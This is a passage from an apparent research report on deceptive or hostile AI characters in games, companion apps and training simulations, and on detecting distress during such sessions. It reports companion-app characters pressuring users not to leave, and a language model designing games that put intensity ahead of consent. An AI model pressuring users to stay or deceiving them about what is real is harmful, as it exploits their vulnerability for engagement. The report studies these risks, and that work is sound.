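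The experiments did not measure distress, but one participant may have felt some. That person later wrote on Reddit that Jessie's reply reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if the relationship ended. The researchers could not have known about this history, and a company with millions of users can't know the histories of most of them.

### When the villain and the company both want the player to stay

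Jessie's line "No, you're not going" would suit any of the captors in *AI2U*, where the player is trying to leave a room in the story and a captor who gave in at once would spoil the game. But the user of a companion app is trying to leave the app itself. The pressure then benefits the company, if anyone, and the user did not consent to it by agreeing to a story.

The study of farewells could not always distinguish between these cases. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive because users like them that way. That explanation is less likely for Replika, which offers each user a single supportive companion and still produced manipulative replies in 31 per cent of the tests.

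A villain's lies can also make money for the studio. Each AI reply costs the studio money, and Valve's *Content Survey*, its guidance for developers on Steam, suggests recovering that cost through the price of the game, a subscription or small payments for the interactions. If the price is fixed, a captor character who keeps the player talking adds to the studio's costs. If the player pays by the message, the same pleading sells more messages, and the player can't tell whether it is part of the story or a way to get them to spend more.

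A studio can keep the two apart by never letting a character discuss payment or respond to the real exit. Typed farewells are harder to handle, since a player who writes "I have to go now" may be trying to trick the captor or may really need to stop playing. The game could ask, in plain text outside the story, whether the player wants to save and quit. This would sometimes spoil a clever escape, but it would let a tired player leave without negotiating with the captor.

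### A language model as game designer

In these games, people decided what kind of threat the character would pose. Niccolo Pescetelli of the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) and Manuel Cebrian of Carlos III University in Madrid tried leaving more of that decision to a language model. According to NJIT's *Researchers Find Ethical Risks Where Mixed-Reality Gaming Meets AI*, they ran seven tests in which they prompted the model to create alternate reality games, whose stories take place in the player's real surroundings. One game began with a player stranded in a city car park.

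The model was good at inventing puzzles and fitting them to a place, though it sometimes lost track of the original story. When the researchers told it "this is not a game", it sometimes took this too literally. They found that it could put intensity ahead of the player's consent, with plots that might lead people to misread reality or think conspiratorially. A horror game inspired by *The Blair Witch Project*, a 1999 film about students lost in the woods, used the player's actions to build fear and made little allowance for their comfort.

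The test is old, and current models may do better. It also examined only what the model wrote, not how players reacted, and the researchers called for user studies. But the problem they found doesn't depend on a weak model. A designer who asks for the most frightening game possible without mentioning consent has unknowingly asked for deception about what is part of the game. If the model also writes a separate story for each player, the producers could have hundreds to correct afterwards, whereas *Sanningen om Marika* had only one.

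### Deceptive design in virtual reality

*Computer-based Deceptive Game Design in Commercial Virtual Reality Games* (Hadan, Zhang-Kennedy and Nacke, 2024) also looked for manipulation in two virtual reality games and a conventional computer game. One researcher played the three games for 46 hours in total and kept a diary, which the team compared with a list of 71 deceptive patterns. They found 17 in the computer game *Overwatch 2*, 15 in the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and 5 in the puzzle adventure *Moss: Book II*.

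Most of the patterns in the first two games concerned spending, time pressure or competition. *Moss* had the fewest patterns, but it was the only one of the three games in which the researcher recorded manipulation by characters or the story, which played on the player's sympathy or pride to prompt actions the player hadn't intended. It was also the only one marked for making players continue before they could save. These two patterns would be worse combined with an AI captor, because a player who doesn't want to lose an hour's progress has a reason to put up with the captor's threats.

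The counts do not measure harm well. The list of deceptive patterns includes adorable characters, which all three games had and few players would complain about. A single expert's diary can show that a pattern exists, but another player might not notice it or might enjoy it.

*Immersive Invaders* (Hadan, Valiquette and colleagues, 2025) used similar diaries to examine privacy in 12 top-rated virtual reality games and apps, and compared them with the companies' privacy policies. Some products had no privacy settings, and the designs often didn't make substantial data transfers clear to users. Most of the deceptive designs appeared on ordinary flat menus, while features specific to virtual reality encouraged people to disclose more. This matters for AI characters because what a player confesses to a sympathetic character is also sent to a company. Players who know that the character is fictional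 may still not know who else can read what they tell it.

### Ratings and labels for dialogue nobody has written yet

Age ratings are based on what a studio can describe before release. PEGI, the rating system used in more than 35 European countries, has five age categories and eight labels for content such as violence. From June 2026, studios submitting new games must also answer questions about purchases, paid random items, communication features and incentives to keep playing, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union online safety programme. The questions about incentives come closest to covering a character that begs people to stay, but none of the four topics is specifically about a character that lies or threatens.

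PEGI (2026) lists Steam among the stores that don't use its system, so the reform doesn't automatically cover games sold there. The law firm Reed Smith notes that games already classified keep their ratings unless updates to their content justify a new one. A studio could change the AI model behind a villain without treating the change as a content update, even though the villain might become much crueller.

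ESRB, the American ratings board, adds notices about location sharing, purchases, contact between users and unrestricted internet access. It has no plans to raise ratings for online features as PEGI has done, TechSpot reports. The notice about contact between users alerts parents to possible contact with strangers, but it doesn't cover game characters, such as a villain, that improvise.

On Steam, a developer's answers to a content survey determine the game's ratings for several regional boards, and Valve checks the answers against the game before release. Developers whose games generate material during play must also explain how they prevent illegal content. Valve refuses games that generate adult-only sexual content live because it considers the legal and customer risks too great. In January 2026, Valve clarified that developers need not declare AI tools that only make their own work more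 efficient (PC Gamer, *Steam updates AI disclosure form*). Players can report illegal AI content with a button in the Steam overlay. Valve could remove a game whose developer fails to control such content, according to Notebookcheck's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026).

These rules could catch serious abuses, but most of what might distress a player is legal. An AI character playing a captor could insist that the game has ended and the danger is real, or exploit a bereavement the player mentioned earlier, without producing any illegal content to report. An AI label wouldn't fill this gap, because it discloses that the character is a machine but not what the character is meant to achieve.

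Content warnings can still work well for themes, because a studio knows, for example, that its game is about kidnapping even if it can't predict what the kidnapper will say next.

The study of farewells offers a practical way to test what characters say. A rating board or store could run several hundred conversations with scripted players who go silent, ask whether this is real, mention a recent death or say goodbye, then publish how often the character responded badly. Such tests would still miss rare failures. When 200 tests find no bad replies, as with Flourish, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (roughly 3 divided by 200). If a million players of a game each had one such conversation, that could mean 15,000 bad replies.

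### Counting exposure without measuring harm

Sales figures show roughly how many people may have encountered a character, and tests like those on the companion apps show how often it behaves in a particular way. Store pages show what buyers could have read beforehand. Somebody has to play the game to find out what the opening screens disclose, or whether the pause menu silences a character in mid-threat.

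This evidence doesn't show how many players were harmed. *MIMESIS* had 6,329 Steam reviews by February 2026, rated "very positive" overall, but the reviewers had chosen a game about distrusting their friends, and someone who quit in distress may never have written a review. Player studies can also miss harm, as with *RogueAI*, where the figures measure how often players identified the liar but not whether anyone was upset.

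A studio could learn more from a small experiment in which players agree to be randomly given either a villain with scripted lines or the AI version. It could then ask them about fear, sleep and trust in their friends that evening and a week later. It would need to survey the people who stopped playing as well.

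## Training simulations with hostile or deceptive characters

The stress of a simulated confrontation is supposed to prepare police recruits for real danger. Unlike a player at home, a recruit who takes off the headset partway through may have to explain why to the instructor who decides whether recruits pass.

Frightening people in training is justified only if the fear teaches them something, or if the lesson would be impossible without it. Medical educators have tested this in randomised trials, with mixed results. Meanwhile, AI characters are making stressful practice much cheaper to provide.

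### Police suspects with adjustable hostility

MILO, which makes police simulators, sells characters that improvise. Police Magazine's *First Look* (2025) explains that an instructor chooses a character, its level of compliance and some phrases for it to use, and generative AI supplies the rest of the conversation. The company's staff told the magazine that this frees the instructor to watch the trainee, and that officers who have finished can't tell the next ones what to expect because the character responds differently each time. This variation makes the exercise harder to grade, since one officer may get an angrier suspect than another at the same setting.

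Researchers at the University of Geneva preferred a virtual suspect that never improvises. In *Virtual Human for Police Training in Virtual Reality*, Tisserand, Bouchoucha and colleagues (2026) describe a program that uses fixed rules to choose from 480 speech clips recorded by an actor. Two settings control whether the suspect has a weapon and how much it resists, on six levels from cooperation to a deadly attack. At level 2, the suspect refuses the officer's first request and obeys the second. At level 3, it gives in at the second request only if the officer follows a procedure that Swiss police learn: explain the risk, set out the options and confirm that force will follow. If the officer omits any of these steps, the suspect becomes more hostile. A human instructor judges whether the officer followed the procedure.

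The team tested the suspect on 58 active-duty Geneva officers. Each had six encounters in a virtual car park, averaging about a minute and a half, and rated the danger after each one from 0 to 4. The average rating was 0.81 at level 2 and 1.46 at level 3. It was 0.85 for an unarmed suspect and 1.99 for one with a wrench. The level and the weapon also affected how much stress officers reported. The officers perceived roughly the threats the designers intended. However, the higher levels are hard to compare because nobody met an armed suspect at level 4 or an unarmed one at level 5.

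The order of the encounters also mattered. Officers who started with calm suspects tended to use too little force later, while those who had faced intense suspects tended to use more. Tisserand and colleagues are analysing this effect separately. If the effect holds up, a recruit could leave a frightening session in good spirits but quicker to use force, and a debriefing about feelings would not reveal the change.

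The researchers decided beforehand how much nausea or dizziness would stop the experiment. Officers already rated their stress after every encounter, so trainers using this system could set a similar limit for stress without asking extra questions.

### Angry patients, pupils and managers

According to Duke University's *AI-Powered VR Nursing Training*, nurses encounter more aggression than any other clinical staff, but hiring actors for the dozens of rehearsals a learner needs costs too much. Duke's virtual reality simulation puts the nurse at the bedside of an aggressive patient whose dialogue and emotions are generated by a large language model. An AI coach then reads the transcript and writes a report on strengths, missed opportunities and better wording. Duke describes no evaluation of the program. Alefragkis, Aloizou and Chougia (2026), in *A Large Language Model-Based Simulation Protocol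 Using ChatGPT*, propose a simulation without a headset, in which new intensive care nurses practise talking to distressed relatives.

Arena Pro's *When the classroom turns virtual* describes a pilot at Jamk, a Finnish university of applied sciences, in May 2025. Six volunteer student teachers each tried to calm an AI pupil who had lost control and thrown something after getting exam results. They had received background material on the pupil a few days earlier. They started when they were ready, took breaks when they wanted and stayed as long as they found useful. An educator then led a discussion of about 30 minutes on their feelings and on who they were as teachers in a difficult situation. These safeguards are good and would be easy to copy, but a pilot with six volunteers can't show how a reluctant student would cope.

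*Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Management for Human-Virtual Agents Interaction in Forum Theatre Inspired Training* (Otofa, Zerenini and colleagues, 2026) describes a French simulator that deals with sexism at work. The trainee first watches a manager patronise a female employee, then discusses the scene with another virtual character. In the last stage, the trainee replays the scene as the employee, while the manager makes remarks such as "you don't have the capacity for this job". A separate program checks the trainee's words and the model's output for problems, and can switch to a prepared script or end the session.

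The system is meant to prepare witnesses to step in, so it is odd that the final stage casts the trainee as the target. Someone who has heard such remarks from a real manager would have to hear them again, now as part of the job. Letting trainees choose to play a colleague in the room would fit the stated aim better. The designers have not yet evaluated the system. Their planned surveys would cover engagement and learning, and could also ask about distress.

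### Keeping a language model angry

Some of the Finnish students found the pupil repetitive or easy to calm. The company Design Interactive had a similar difficulty with characters for American military training, in which people practise conversations about sensitive workplace violations. *LLMs Can Talk, but Can They Behave?* (Benton, Campbell and Riley, 2026) reported that the characters accepted apologies unrealistically fast and drifted towards cooperation. They could seem nervous briefly but struggled to stay angry, defensive or domineering through a long conversation.

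The company therefore added software around the model. This software scores how well the trainee is handling the conversation, tracks the character's emotional state and adjusts the character's resistance to match. The abstract gives no number of trainees and no comparison with the unmodified model, so it describes a problem the developers noticed but doesn't show how well they solved it.

A character that makes peace too easily is a problem for trainers, but it also gives distressed trainees some protection. Developers who remove this tendency need to replace it with a clear rule for when the character backs down. In the company's design, the character's resistance depends on the trainee's performance, so a trainee who is too upset to perform well might face a harsher character. The character should resist less when the trainee is distressed, whatever the trainee's score.

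Shidara, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing escalation in customer service*, also combine a language model with fixed rules, in a system that trains call-centre staff in Japan with an angry virtual customer. Each time the employee speaks, the model marks whether the reply contains empathy, an apology, a proposal, assertiveness or distancing. The rules then determine whether the customer calms down or gets angrier, and the model writes the customer's next line to match. A virtual coach gives feedback afterwards.

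Shidara and colleagues tested the training on 12 employees. Six practised with simulated difficult customers, and six used the same system for conversations unrelated to customer service. Straight after training, the first group's motivation to change their behaviour was about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. Over four weeks, changes in self-rated skill and productivity were similar in both groups, though slightly better in the comparison group. All these estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no real difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that enthusiasm straight after a session is not evidence that the training works, particularly when the question closely matches what people have just practised.

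### Briefings, consent and grades

Healthcare trainers have thought about these problems longer than most. The International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning (INACSL) publishes standards of best practice. A typical session has a pre-briefing, a scenario and a debriefing. The pre-briefing is partly meant to create psychological safety, which means that people can experiment and fail without fearing the consequences.

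Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, explain how instructors get permission to mislead trainees. In the pre-briefing, the instructor proposes a "fiction contract", under which trainees agree to engage with the scenario, behave professionally and keep what happens confidential. The instructor also explains where the equipment is unrealistic and says that unexpected things may happen. The instructor can then reasonably conceal that the patient is about to collapse, because trainees who knew would have nothing to diagnose. Alinier and Oriot call this "benevolent deception", though it is authorised deception.

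According to Alinier and Oriot, trainees may feel deceived if the briefing was poor, the scenario contained a trick such as tampered equipment, or the exercise was unannounced and nobody had consented. They think deception is generally acceptable if trainees have agreed to a realistic situation, will benefit from the deception, and get a debriefing that explains the reasons for it. They base this on 55 years of combined experience rather than a trial. The benefit condition is also easy to abuse, because the instructor who wants to use the trick usually decides whether it is educational.

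Trials of the whole approach are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of briefing or debriefing. In *The effect of de-escalation simulation training on empowerment and confidence*, psychiatric nursing students had 12 sessions over eight weeks, including eight with actors playing aggressive patients. Debriefings followed the INACSL standards. These students gained more confidence in coping with aggression than classmates who had only the ordinary curriculum, and the researchers reported no adverse events. Because the classmates had no simulation, it is unclear how much the standards contributed to the result. The trial also measured confidence immediately after the course, which may not predict how well a nurse handles an angry patient.

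Psychological safety is harder to promise when a computer is marking the trainee. Algravez Velarde, Tyerman and Fallavollita (2026), in *Automated assessment of healthcare de-escalation communication skills*, had 20 nursing students practise with a conversational AI and compared ways of automatically scoring their replies on 11 skills. Such scores could give students useful feedback, but students who think the scores will affect their grades have a reason to be cautious. The Japanese call-centre study kept training results out of workplace evaluations. Schools could likewise keep the scores out of grades and tell students so before they start.

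### When the simulated patient dies

Medical trainers often use manikins, and some simulate a patient's unexpected death. This is useful for studying stressful deception because researchers can give two groups the same emergency and change only whether the simulated patient dies.

Rajendran, Ezhilkugan and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Simulated Patient Death on Learner's Stress and Knowledge Retention*, reviewed six randomised trials with 384 learners. In the four trials they could combine, a simulated death increased stress or anxiety by 0.63 standard deviations. They rated this evidence as low-certainty because the trials had weaknesses and their results varied widely.

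*Impact of Unexpected Death in a Simulation Scenario on Skill Retention* (Khanduja, Bould and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident led a team through a 13-minute simulated cardiac arrest that ended in either death or recovery, whatever the resident did. Three months later, the residents handled another simulated arrest, and raters who did not know which ending each resident had seen scored recordings of it. Both groups averaged 29.4 for crisis management on a scale from 6 to 42. The death caused more short-term anxiety and negative emotion than the recovery did, but it made no measurable difference to skill.

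| Learners | Later performance when the patient died or could die |
|---|---|
| 116 final-year medical students | Less competent after three months |
| 26 medical students | No detectable difference after six months |
| 24 first-year anaesthesiology residents | Better after six weeks |
| 50 second-year anaesthesiology residents | Better after six months |
| 48 first-year anaesthesiology residents | Treated the patient faster |
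| 46 residents from various specialties (Khanduja and colleagues) | No difference after three months |

The first five rows come from the review, which counts three trials in favour of simulated death, one against and one neutral. This count overstates the case for it. The unfavourable trial had 116 learners, while the three favourable trials had 122 in total. In one of the favourable trials, the groups also differed in whether a supervisor helped them, so the simulated death may not have caused the improvement.

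Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people learn little when they are bored or overwhelmed and most at some level of stress in between, which varies from person to person. Stress close to the time of learning may also help people remember. The first explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any result, since researchers who find worse learning can always conclude that the stress was too high. They recommend simulated death for selected students with a skilled debriefer, but none of the six trials compared skilled debriefers with unskilled ones.

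The theory suggests that trainers should adjust the stress to the trainee. Unlike a manikin scenario with a fixed ending, an AI character could start mildly and become harsher only while the trainee is still thinking and responding sensibly.

Anxiety after a simulated death may not last. *Effect of simulated patient death on emergency worker's anxiety* describes a French trial of 120 emergency staff and trainees, whose anxiety fell after the training whether or not the simulated patient had died. Students may find a simulated death harder, since emergency staff have often seen real ones. In *Experiences of medical students and nursing trainees from unexpected death*, trainees reported mostly negative feelings, and both the surprise and the debriefing influenced what they took from the experience.

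The fixed endings also give false feedback about competence to residents who do everything right and watch the patient die, much like the made-up test scores given to students in the debriefing experiments. The researchers in the Canadian trial obtained consent through deception and did not reveal in the debriefing after the first session that they had chosen the ending. Residents may therefore have wondered for three months whether they could have saved the patient. The researchers had to keep the secret for the second test to work, but an ordinary course doesn't require this secrecy. The instructor can say at once that no treatment would have changed the outcome.

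### Drills that people mistake for emergencies

On 21 December 2022, the Hawthorn Center, a children's psychiatric hospital in Michigan, held an unannounced drill in which someone at the front desk said over the speakers that two armed men were inside and had fired shots. Staff hid under desks, barricaded doors and tried to protect the children, and people texted their families and called the emergency services. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that a judge approved a $13 million settlement of the resulting lawsuit.

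This was the most extreme form of deception about the frame. Most simulators avoid this confusion because a trainee who puts on a headset knows the exercise has begun. An AI character that phoned a nurse during a normal shift, pretending to be a violent relative, would give the nurse no sign that the call was an exercise.

About 95 per cent of American public schools hold active-shooter drills, which range from quietly locking the classroom door to simulations with actors, blank shots and fake blood. *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a National Academies report requested by Congress, found limited and mixed evidence on how the drills affect mental health. In some studies people felt better prepared after a drill, and in others they felt more afraid. No study has compared different types of drill directly.

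The committee still recommended that states ban deception and highly realistic simulations in school drills, and that schools announce every drill in advance. It also opposed requiring all staff to take part in simulations. It argued mainly that drills are supposed to teach people what to do, and that people learn badly when they are terrified. It found no evidence that deception or simulated violence makes anyone feel better prepared. Insurers have reported rising medical bills for staff injured during drills.

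The committee has no direct evidence that realism causes harm either. But pupils have to attend school and didn't choose to be frightened, so people who want to deceive them should have to show a benefit first. The committee was not asked to judge whether drills save lives, and its objection to deception doesn't depend on whether they do, because a school can practise locking doors just as well after announcing that it is a drill.

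In *Drills or Distress?*, Temple, Baumler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,033 students in a long-running study and found that girls, students with disabilities and those with probable anxiety or suicidal thoughts were more likely to feel anxious after a drill. Advance notice would let schools make other arrangements for these students, but only about half of schools give it to students or parents, according to CALO News, which cites the research organisation RAND.

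The US Department of Education accepts drills at an unknown time if people know that one is coming. This form of authorised deception preserves some surprise. The National Academies committee dislikes these drills too, and says organisers must still announce at the start that it is a drill. Advance notice doesn't remove all distress. Some people told the committee that pupils became upset when staff rattled classroom door handles to check the locks, even though the pupils knew it would happen.

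### Fake e-mails from the employer

Companies also deceive their own staff with phishing tests, which imitate the e-mails criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who clicks may get a short lesson. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a company sent more than 13,000 such e-mails during 2024 and targeted nobody more than ten times. The researchers split employees into 30 random groups to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other. One message advertised a Halloween raffle for all employees.

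Trainers can teach people about phishing openly and use deception only to test them afterwards. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 university experiment that took this approach. Some people learned rules for spotting phishing, others learned to pause and pay attention, and others had no training. Ten days later, the researchers sent everyone a fake e-mail asking for their university login. Those who had learned to pause were the least likely to fall for it.

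An employer could tell staff at the start of the year that it will send fake e-mails without saying when. That notice would be enough for most messages, but not for a false promise of a bonus. Such a message is realistic, because criminals do exploit people's hopes about money. But the employer could actually pay a bonus, so staff have good reason to take its messages about pay seriously. When the employer reveals the test, staff learn that there is no bonus, so the dehoaxing itself causes the disappointment. A trainer could avoid this by showing everyone an example of the fake offer in an ordinary lesson.

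Click rates in phishing tests don't measure whether staff resent the tests. A falling rate can look like success even when some of the fall comes from staff who have stopped trusting genuine messages from their employer. To detect either problem, a company would need to ask staff anonymously how they felt about the tests and check how many now ignore real announcements.

### Who should lead the debriefing

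Debriefing takes up experienced staff's time, so trainers are interested in using AI for it. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Into Extended Reality Debriefing in Healthcare Simulation* (Khan, Hasan and Ismail, 2026) reviewed research published between 2015 and 2025 on simulations in virtual and augmented reality. The systems it found measure performance, analyse what people said, ask reflective questions or combine speech with data such as gaze and heart rate. Most of the studies were pilots or prototypes, and few compared AI with human debriefers. There was little evidence that the systems changed how people later behaved at work.

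Khan and colleagues recommend that AI prepare material such as a transcript, a list of key moments and suggested questions, while a human facilitator remains responsible for psychological safety and for interpreting what happened. They worry that software may miss emotional nuance, give misleading feedback or mishear people with unfamiliar accents. Detailed data may also turn the discussion into a technical audit, such as a review of response times with a nurse who has just been screamed at.

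The case for AI is that it is available immediately, treats everyone the same and can work from a full record. In the Finnish pilot, the educators stayed outside the room during the simulation, so they depended on what the student teachers chose to tell them, and a transcript would have helped. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, an AI with a transcript also did well at correcting lies told by another AI.

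The preference for human facilitators rests on judgement rather than experiment, because there are so few comparisons. A human facilitator may not relieve the distress either, as the trials of false feedback showed, but unlike a written report, they can notice that someone is crying, end the exercise, arrange for a colleague to cover the next shift or check on the person in the evening. They can also admit that a scene was badly designed, which is more useful than coaching the trainee to cope with it.

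Duke's automatic report might therefore work well after a nurse's tenth practice with a mildly rude patient, when the nurse mainly wants better wording. After a first encounter with a violent patient, it would be a poor substitute for a person, because the nurse would be alone with a list of missed opportunities just after being shouted at.

Records also need protection. Khan and colleagues advise trainers to record only people who opt in, anonymise the data and keep it no longer than necessary. They also say that humans, not AI, should decide whether someone is competent. Both points matter to trainees. A recruit may tell a trusted instructor that the simulated suspect brought back memories of a violent father, but is unlikely to tell a program whose transcripts go to the police department.

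## How well distress can be detected during a session

A debriefing often leaves people as upset as they were before it, so operators need to notice distress while the scene is still running. They can ask participants how they feel, have someone watch them, or use software that interprets pulse, sweat, voice, face or words. Asking is the simplest method and still the best for telling distress from the excitement that visitors to a frightening show have paid for. Sensors mostly measure how excited a person's body is, which can look similar in both cases.

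### Asking and watching

Therapists who expose patients to things they fear often use the Subjective Units of Distress Scale, on which people rate their current distress as a number. In *Virtual Reality–Based Exposure With 360° Environments for Social Anxiety Disorder*, people with social anxiety disorder gave significantly higher ratings in virtual social situations than a comparison group did, as expected if the scale works.

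The evidence for other quick ratings is weaker. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review of stress questions that people answer on their phones, found relatively few studies with robust evidence that the questions were valid or reliable. Researchers had often adapted the questions from questionnaires not designed to measure stress at a particular moment.

Staff should ask whether a participant wants to carry on, rather than how scared they are, because a high fear rating may just mean that the scene is working. Tashjian, Fedrigo and colleagues, in *Contextual and endogenous effects on physiology during a haunted house fear induction*, studied 156 paying visitors to a prison-themed haunted house, whose threats included electric shocks and simulated suffocation. Afterwards, the visitors rated their fear at an average of 7.2 out of 10. A rule that stopped the show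 at 7 would have ended it early for many of them, although on average they had expected slightly more fear than they felt. Staff should also ask in private, because a visitor may not want to look weak in front of a friend, or a recruit in front of an instructor.

An observer can notice when someone says "fine" while crying, and knows what has just happened in the story. It is less clear how often observers judge distress correctly. For *Playing With Fear*, Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues watched 110 visitors to a Danish haunted house on closed-circuit monitors and had independent coders analyse their behaviour. The study was about fear and enjoyment, and did not test whether an observer could pick out a visitor who needed help. A theatre could test its own staff by showing them recordings, asking which visitors had wanted to stop, and comparing the staff's answers with what the visitors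 said afterwards.

### Sensors and software

According to *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025), most studies in controlled settings report that stress detectors are 85 to 95 per cent accurate, but researchers have done too little to check whether the detectors work elsewhere.

Stress detectors tend to do worse when researchers test them outside the setting where they were trained. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, tested ways of detecting stress from skin conductance on recordings of 95 people from five earlier datasets. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, one of the best methods averaged 0.44 on new people in the setting where it had been trained. Every detector trained on one dataset did worse on another. In one case, the detector labelled almost everything as stress, so it caught 95.2 per cent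 of the stressful periods but recognised only 3.4 per cent of the calm ones.

Liu and Ning think adjusting the alarm threshold might correct much of that error. When they retrained another model with labelled recordings from the new setting, its average score rose from 0.22 to 0.41, about the same as in a familiar setting. A theatre would need similar labelled recordings of its own visitors, so it would have to ask many of them how they felt before it could rely on a sensor.

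Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, report better results from 19 datasets of pulse and skin conductance. Models trained on recordings from everyday life performed well on laboratory recordings, with an F1 score of 0.79. (F1 combines the share of cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) However, a theatre would more often need a detector developed in a laboratory to work in a noisy building.

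Detectors also work much better on some people than on others. *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025) describes a system that combined heart rate, skin conductance and gas sensors. It was tested on each of 24 people in turn, after being trained on the other 23. The system was right 65.3 per cent of the time overall, but only 38.9 per cent for one person and 93.5 per cent for another.

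Psychological stress is especially easy to miss. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026), Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues studied only six adults, who rested, cycled hard, and did a mock job interview followed by mental arithmetic, on separate days. The wearable sensors identified 83 per cent of the cycling periods but only half of the interview and arithmetic periods, and the system classified the other half as rest. Adding cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, raised detection of the interview and arithmetic periods to 83 per cent. But cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the tasks began, when a one-hour show would be nearly over.

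In the closest test to an AI training scene, 52 healthcare students managed a severe allergic reaction in virtual reality (Mikkonen, Butkeviciute and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Safe Hybrid AI–XR Simulations for Healthcare Communication and Interaction Training*). Their hearts beat faster when they talked with AI characters than when they rested or followed a script. A program that sorted the recordings into rest, low stress and high stress was up to 70 per cent accurate, but it often confused low stress with high stress, and a stop rule needs to tell them apart. The researchers analysed the data after the sessions, so they could not use the results to help students during them.

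Distress remains hard to detect from voices and faces. The 2025 survey of wearable sensors mentions a 2021 study that detected stress from voices in virtual interviews with 61 per cent accuracy. Comas, Vera and colleagues (2025), in *CAST-Phys*, filmed 61 people watching short emotional videos and found that bodily signals were more informative than facial expressions. A virtual reality headset would also hide much of the face. In a text game, software has little besides the player's words, and someone who types "I can't take this any more" may be distressed or may be playing the part of a prisoner.

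All these figures need careful reading because researchers often label a period as stressful if the person was doing a stressful task. A detector trained on such labels can learn to recognise a task, such as mental arithmetic, without learning to recognise when someone is distressed and wants to leave.

### Fear that people enjoy

In the Danish haunted house, visitors wore heart rate monitors through nearly 50 rooms and rated their fear and enjoyment of particular encounters. They enjoyed moderate fear most, and enjoyed themselves less when they were bored or terrified. Large swings in heart rate increased steadily with fear, while enjoyment was highest when smaller fluctuations were at a moderate level. A rising signal could therefore mean that a visitor's enjoyment was still increasing or had already begun to fall.

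How long the reaction lasts may be more revealing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* reports that visitors often had unpleasant feelings after their heart rates rose and fell frequently over a longer period. This is the most promising warning sign in the research on haunted houses, but nobody has shown that it can identify a visitor who needs help. The study also measured enjoyment, and someone can dislike a scare without being harmed by it.

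Sensors can detect a fright more reliably than they can show whether it is a problem. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) combined physiological signals to distinguish startle from people's normal state with 88.8 per cent accuracy. A haunted house startles people on purpose, so an alarm based on this method would mostly be set off by intended scares.

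Tashjian and colleagues found that visitors who reported more fear also had slightly more frequent bursts of sweating, about 0.6 more per room for each extra point on a ten-point fear scale. People who went in with more friends than strangers had higher skin conductance overall. A detector might therefore flag someone who is enjoying the experience with friends and miss someone who is distressed among strangers.

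Stress scores from consumer watches can also be a poor guide to distress. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues compared Garmin stress scores with what 781 students reported over three months. The two were almost unrelated. When students' own ratings rose by one standard deviation, the watch's score rose by only 0.026. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, van der Mee and colleagues followed 95 students for 28 days and found that the Garmin score was associated with intense positive moods but not with intense negative ones. Eiko Fried, one of Siepe's co-authors, told Leiden University (2025) that a faster heartbeat could mean someone is afraid, excited or sexually aroused.

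Garmin's formula may be partly at fault. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues found in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* that plain heart rate was more closely related to reported stress than the watch's score was. Students' daily moods are also milder than terror, so a watch might detect distress better in a haunted house.

Physiological signals would not be easy to interpret even in someone known to be afraid. In *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues (2024) showed students 20-second videos of heights, spiders and threatening social encounters, including an interrogation by three police officers. How heart rate and skin conductance related to reported fear varied by situation and by person. A distress alarm tuned on theatre visitors fleeing a man with a chainsaw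 may therefore fail on visitors sitting opposite an interrogator.

### A worked example with 1,000 visitors

Suppose 1,000 people visit the interrogation show and 30 of them become seriously distressed. A detector catches 80 per cent of those 30 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 970. It raises 121 alerts, of which 24 are correct and 97 are false, and it misses 6 distressed people. Although this detector is better than most of those above, only about one in five of its alerts is correct, because so few visitors are distressed.

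If each alert stopped the show automatically, 97 people would lose an evening they were coping with or enjoying. Staff would soon learn that most alerts were false, and might start ignoring them. If staff instead responded to each alert by asking the visitor whether they wanted to continue, those 97 people would lose about a minute each. All 121 checks would take roughly two hours of staff time over 1,000 visits.

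A check-in can also miss distress. If a quarter of the distressed visitors who were asked said they were fine, the theatre would help 18 of the 30 and would need another way to reach the remaining 12.

Making the detector more sensitive means it misses less distress but raises more false alarms. The last row of this table uses the rates from the Liu and Ning detector that labelled almost everything as stress.

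| Detector | Alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts | Distressed visitors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80 per cent, wrongly flags 10 per cent | 121 | 24 | 97 | 6 |
| Catches 50 per cent, wrongly flags 2 per cent | 34 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Catches 95.2 per cent, wrongly flags 96.6 per cent | 966 | 29 | 937 | 1 |

These figures are error rates per visit, but many detectors make a new decision every half-minute, or 120 in a one-hour show. If a detector had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a calm visitor at each decision, and the errors were independent, it would flag almost every calm visitor at least once. To flag only 10 per cent of them over the whole hour, it would have to make no more than about one false alarm in 1,100 decisions. In practice, errors probably cluster in the same people, which would make that target easier to reach. An operator buying a detector should still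 ask the seller whether its false alarm rate is per visit or per decision.

### Who can stop the scene

The scene should always stop at once when the participant asks, because the participant knows best whether they want to leave, and false alarms are rare. But many people who want to stop don't say so. In the virtual version of Milgram's experiment in London, only about half of the participants who wanted to stop did so.

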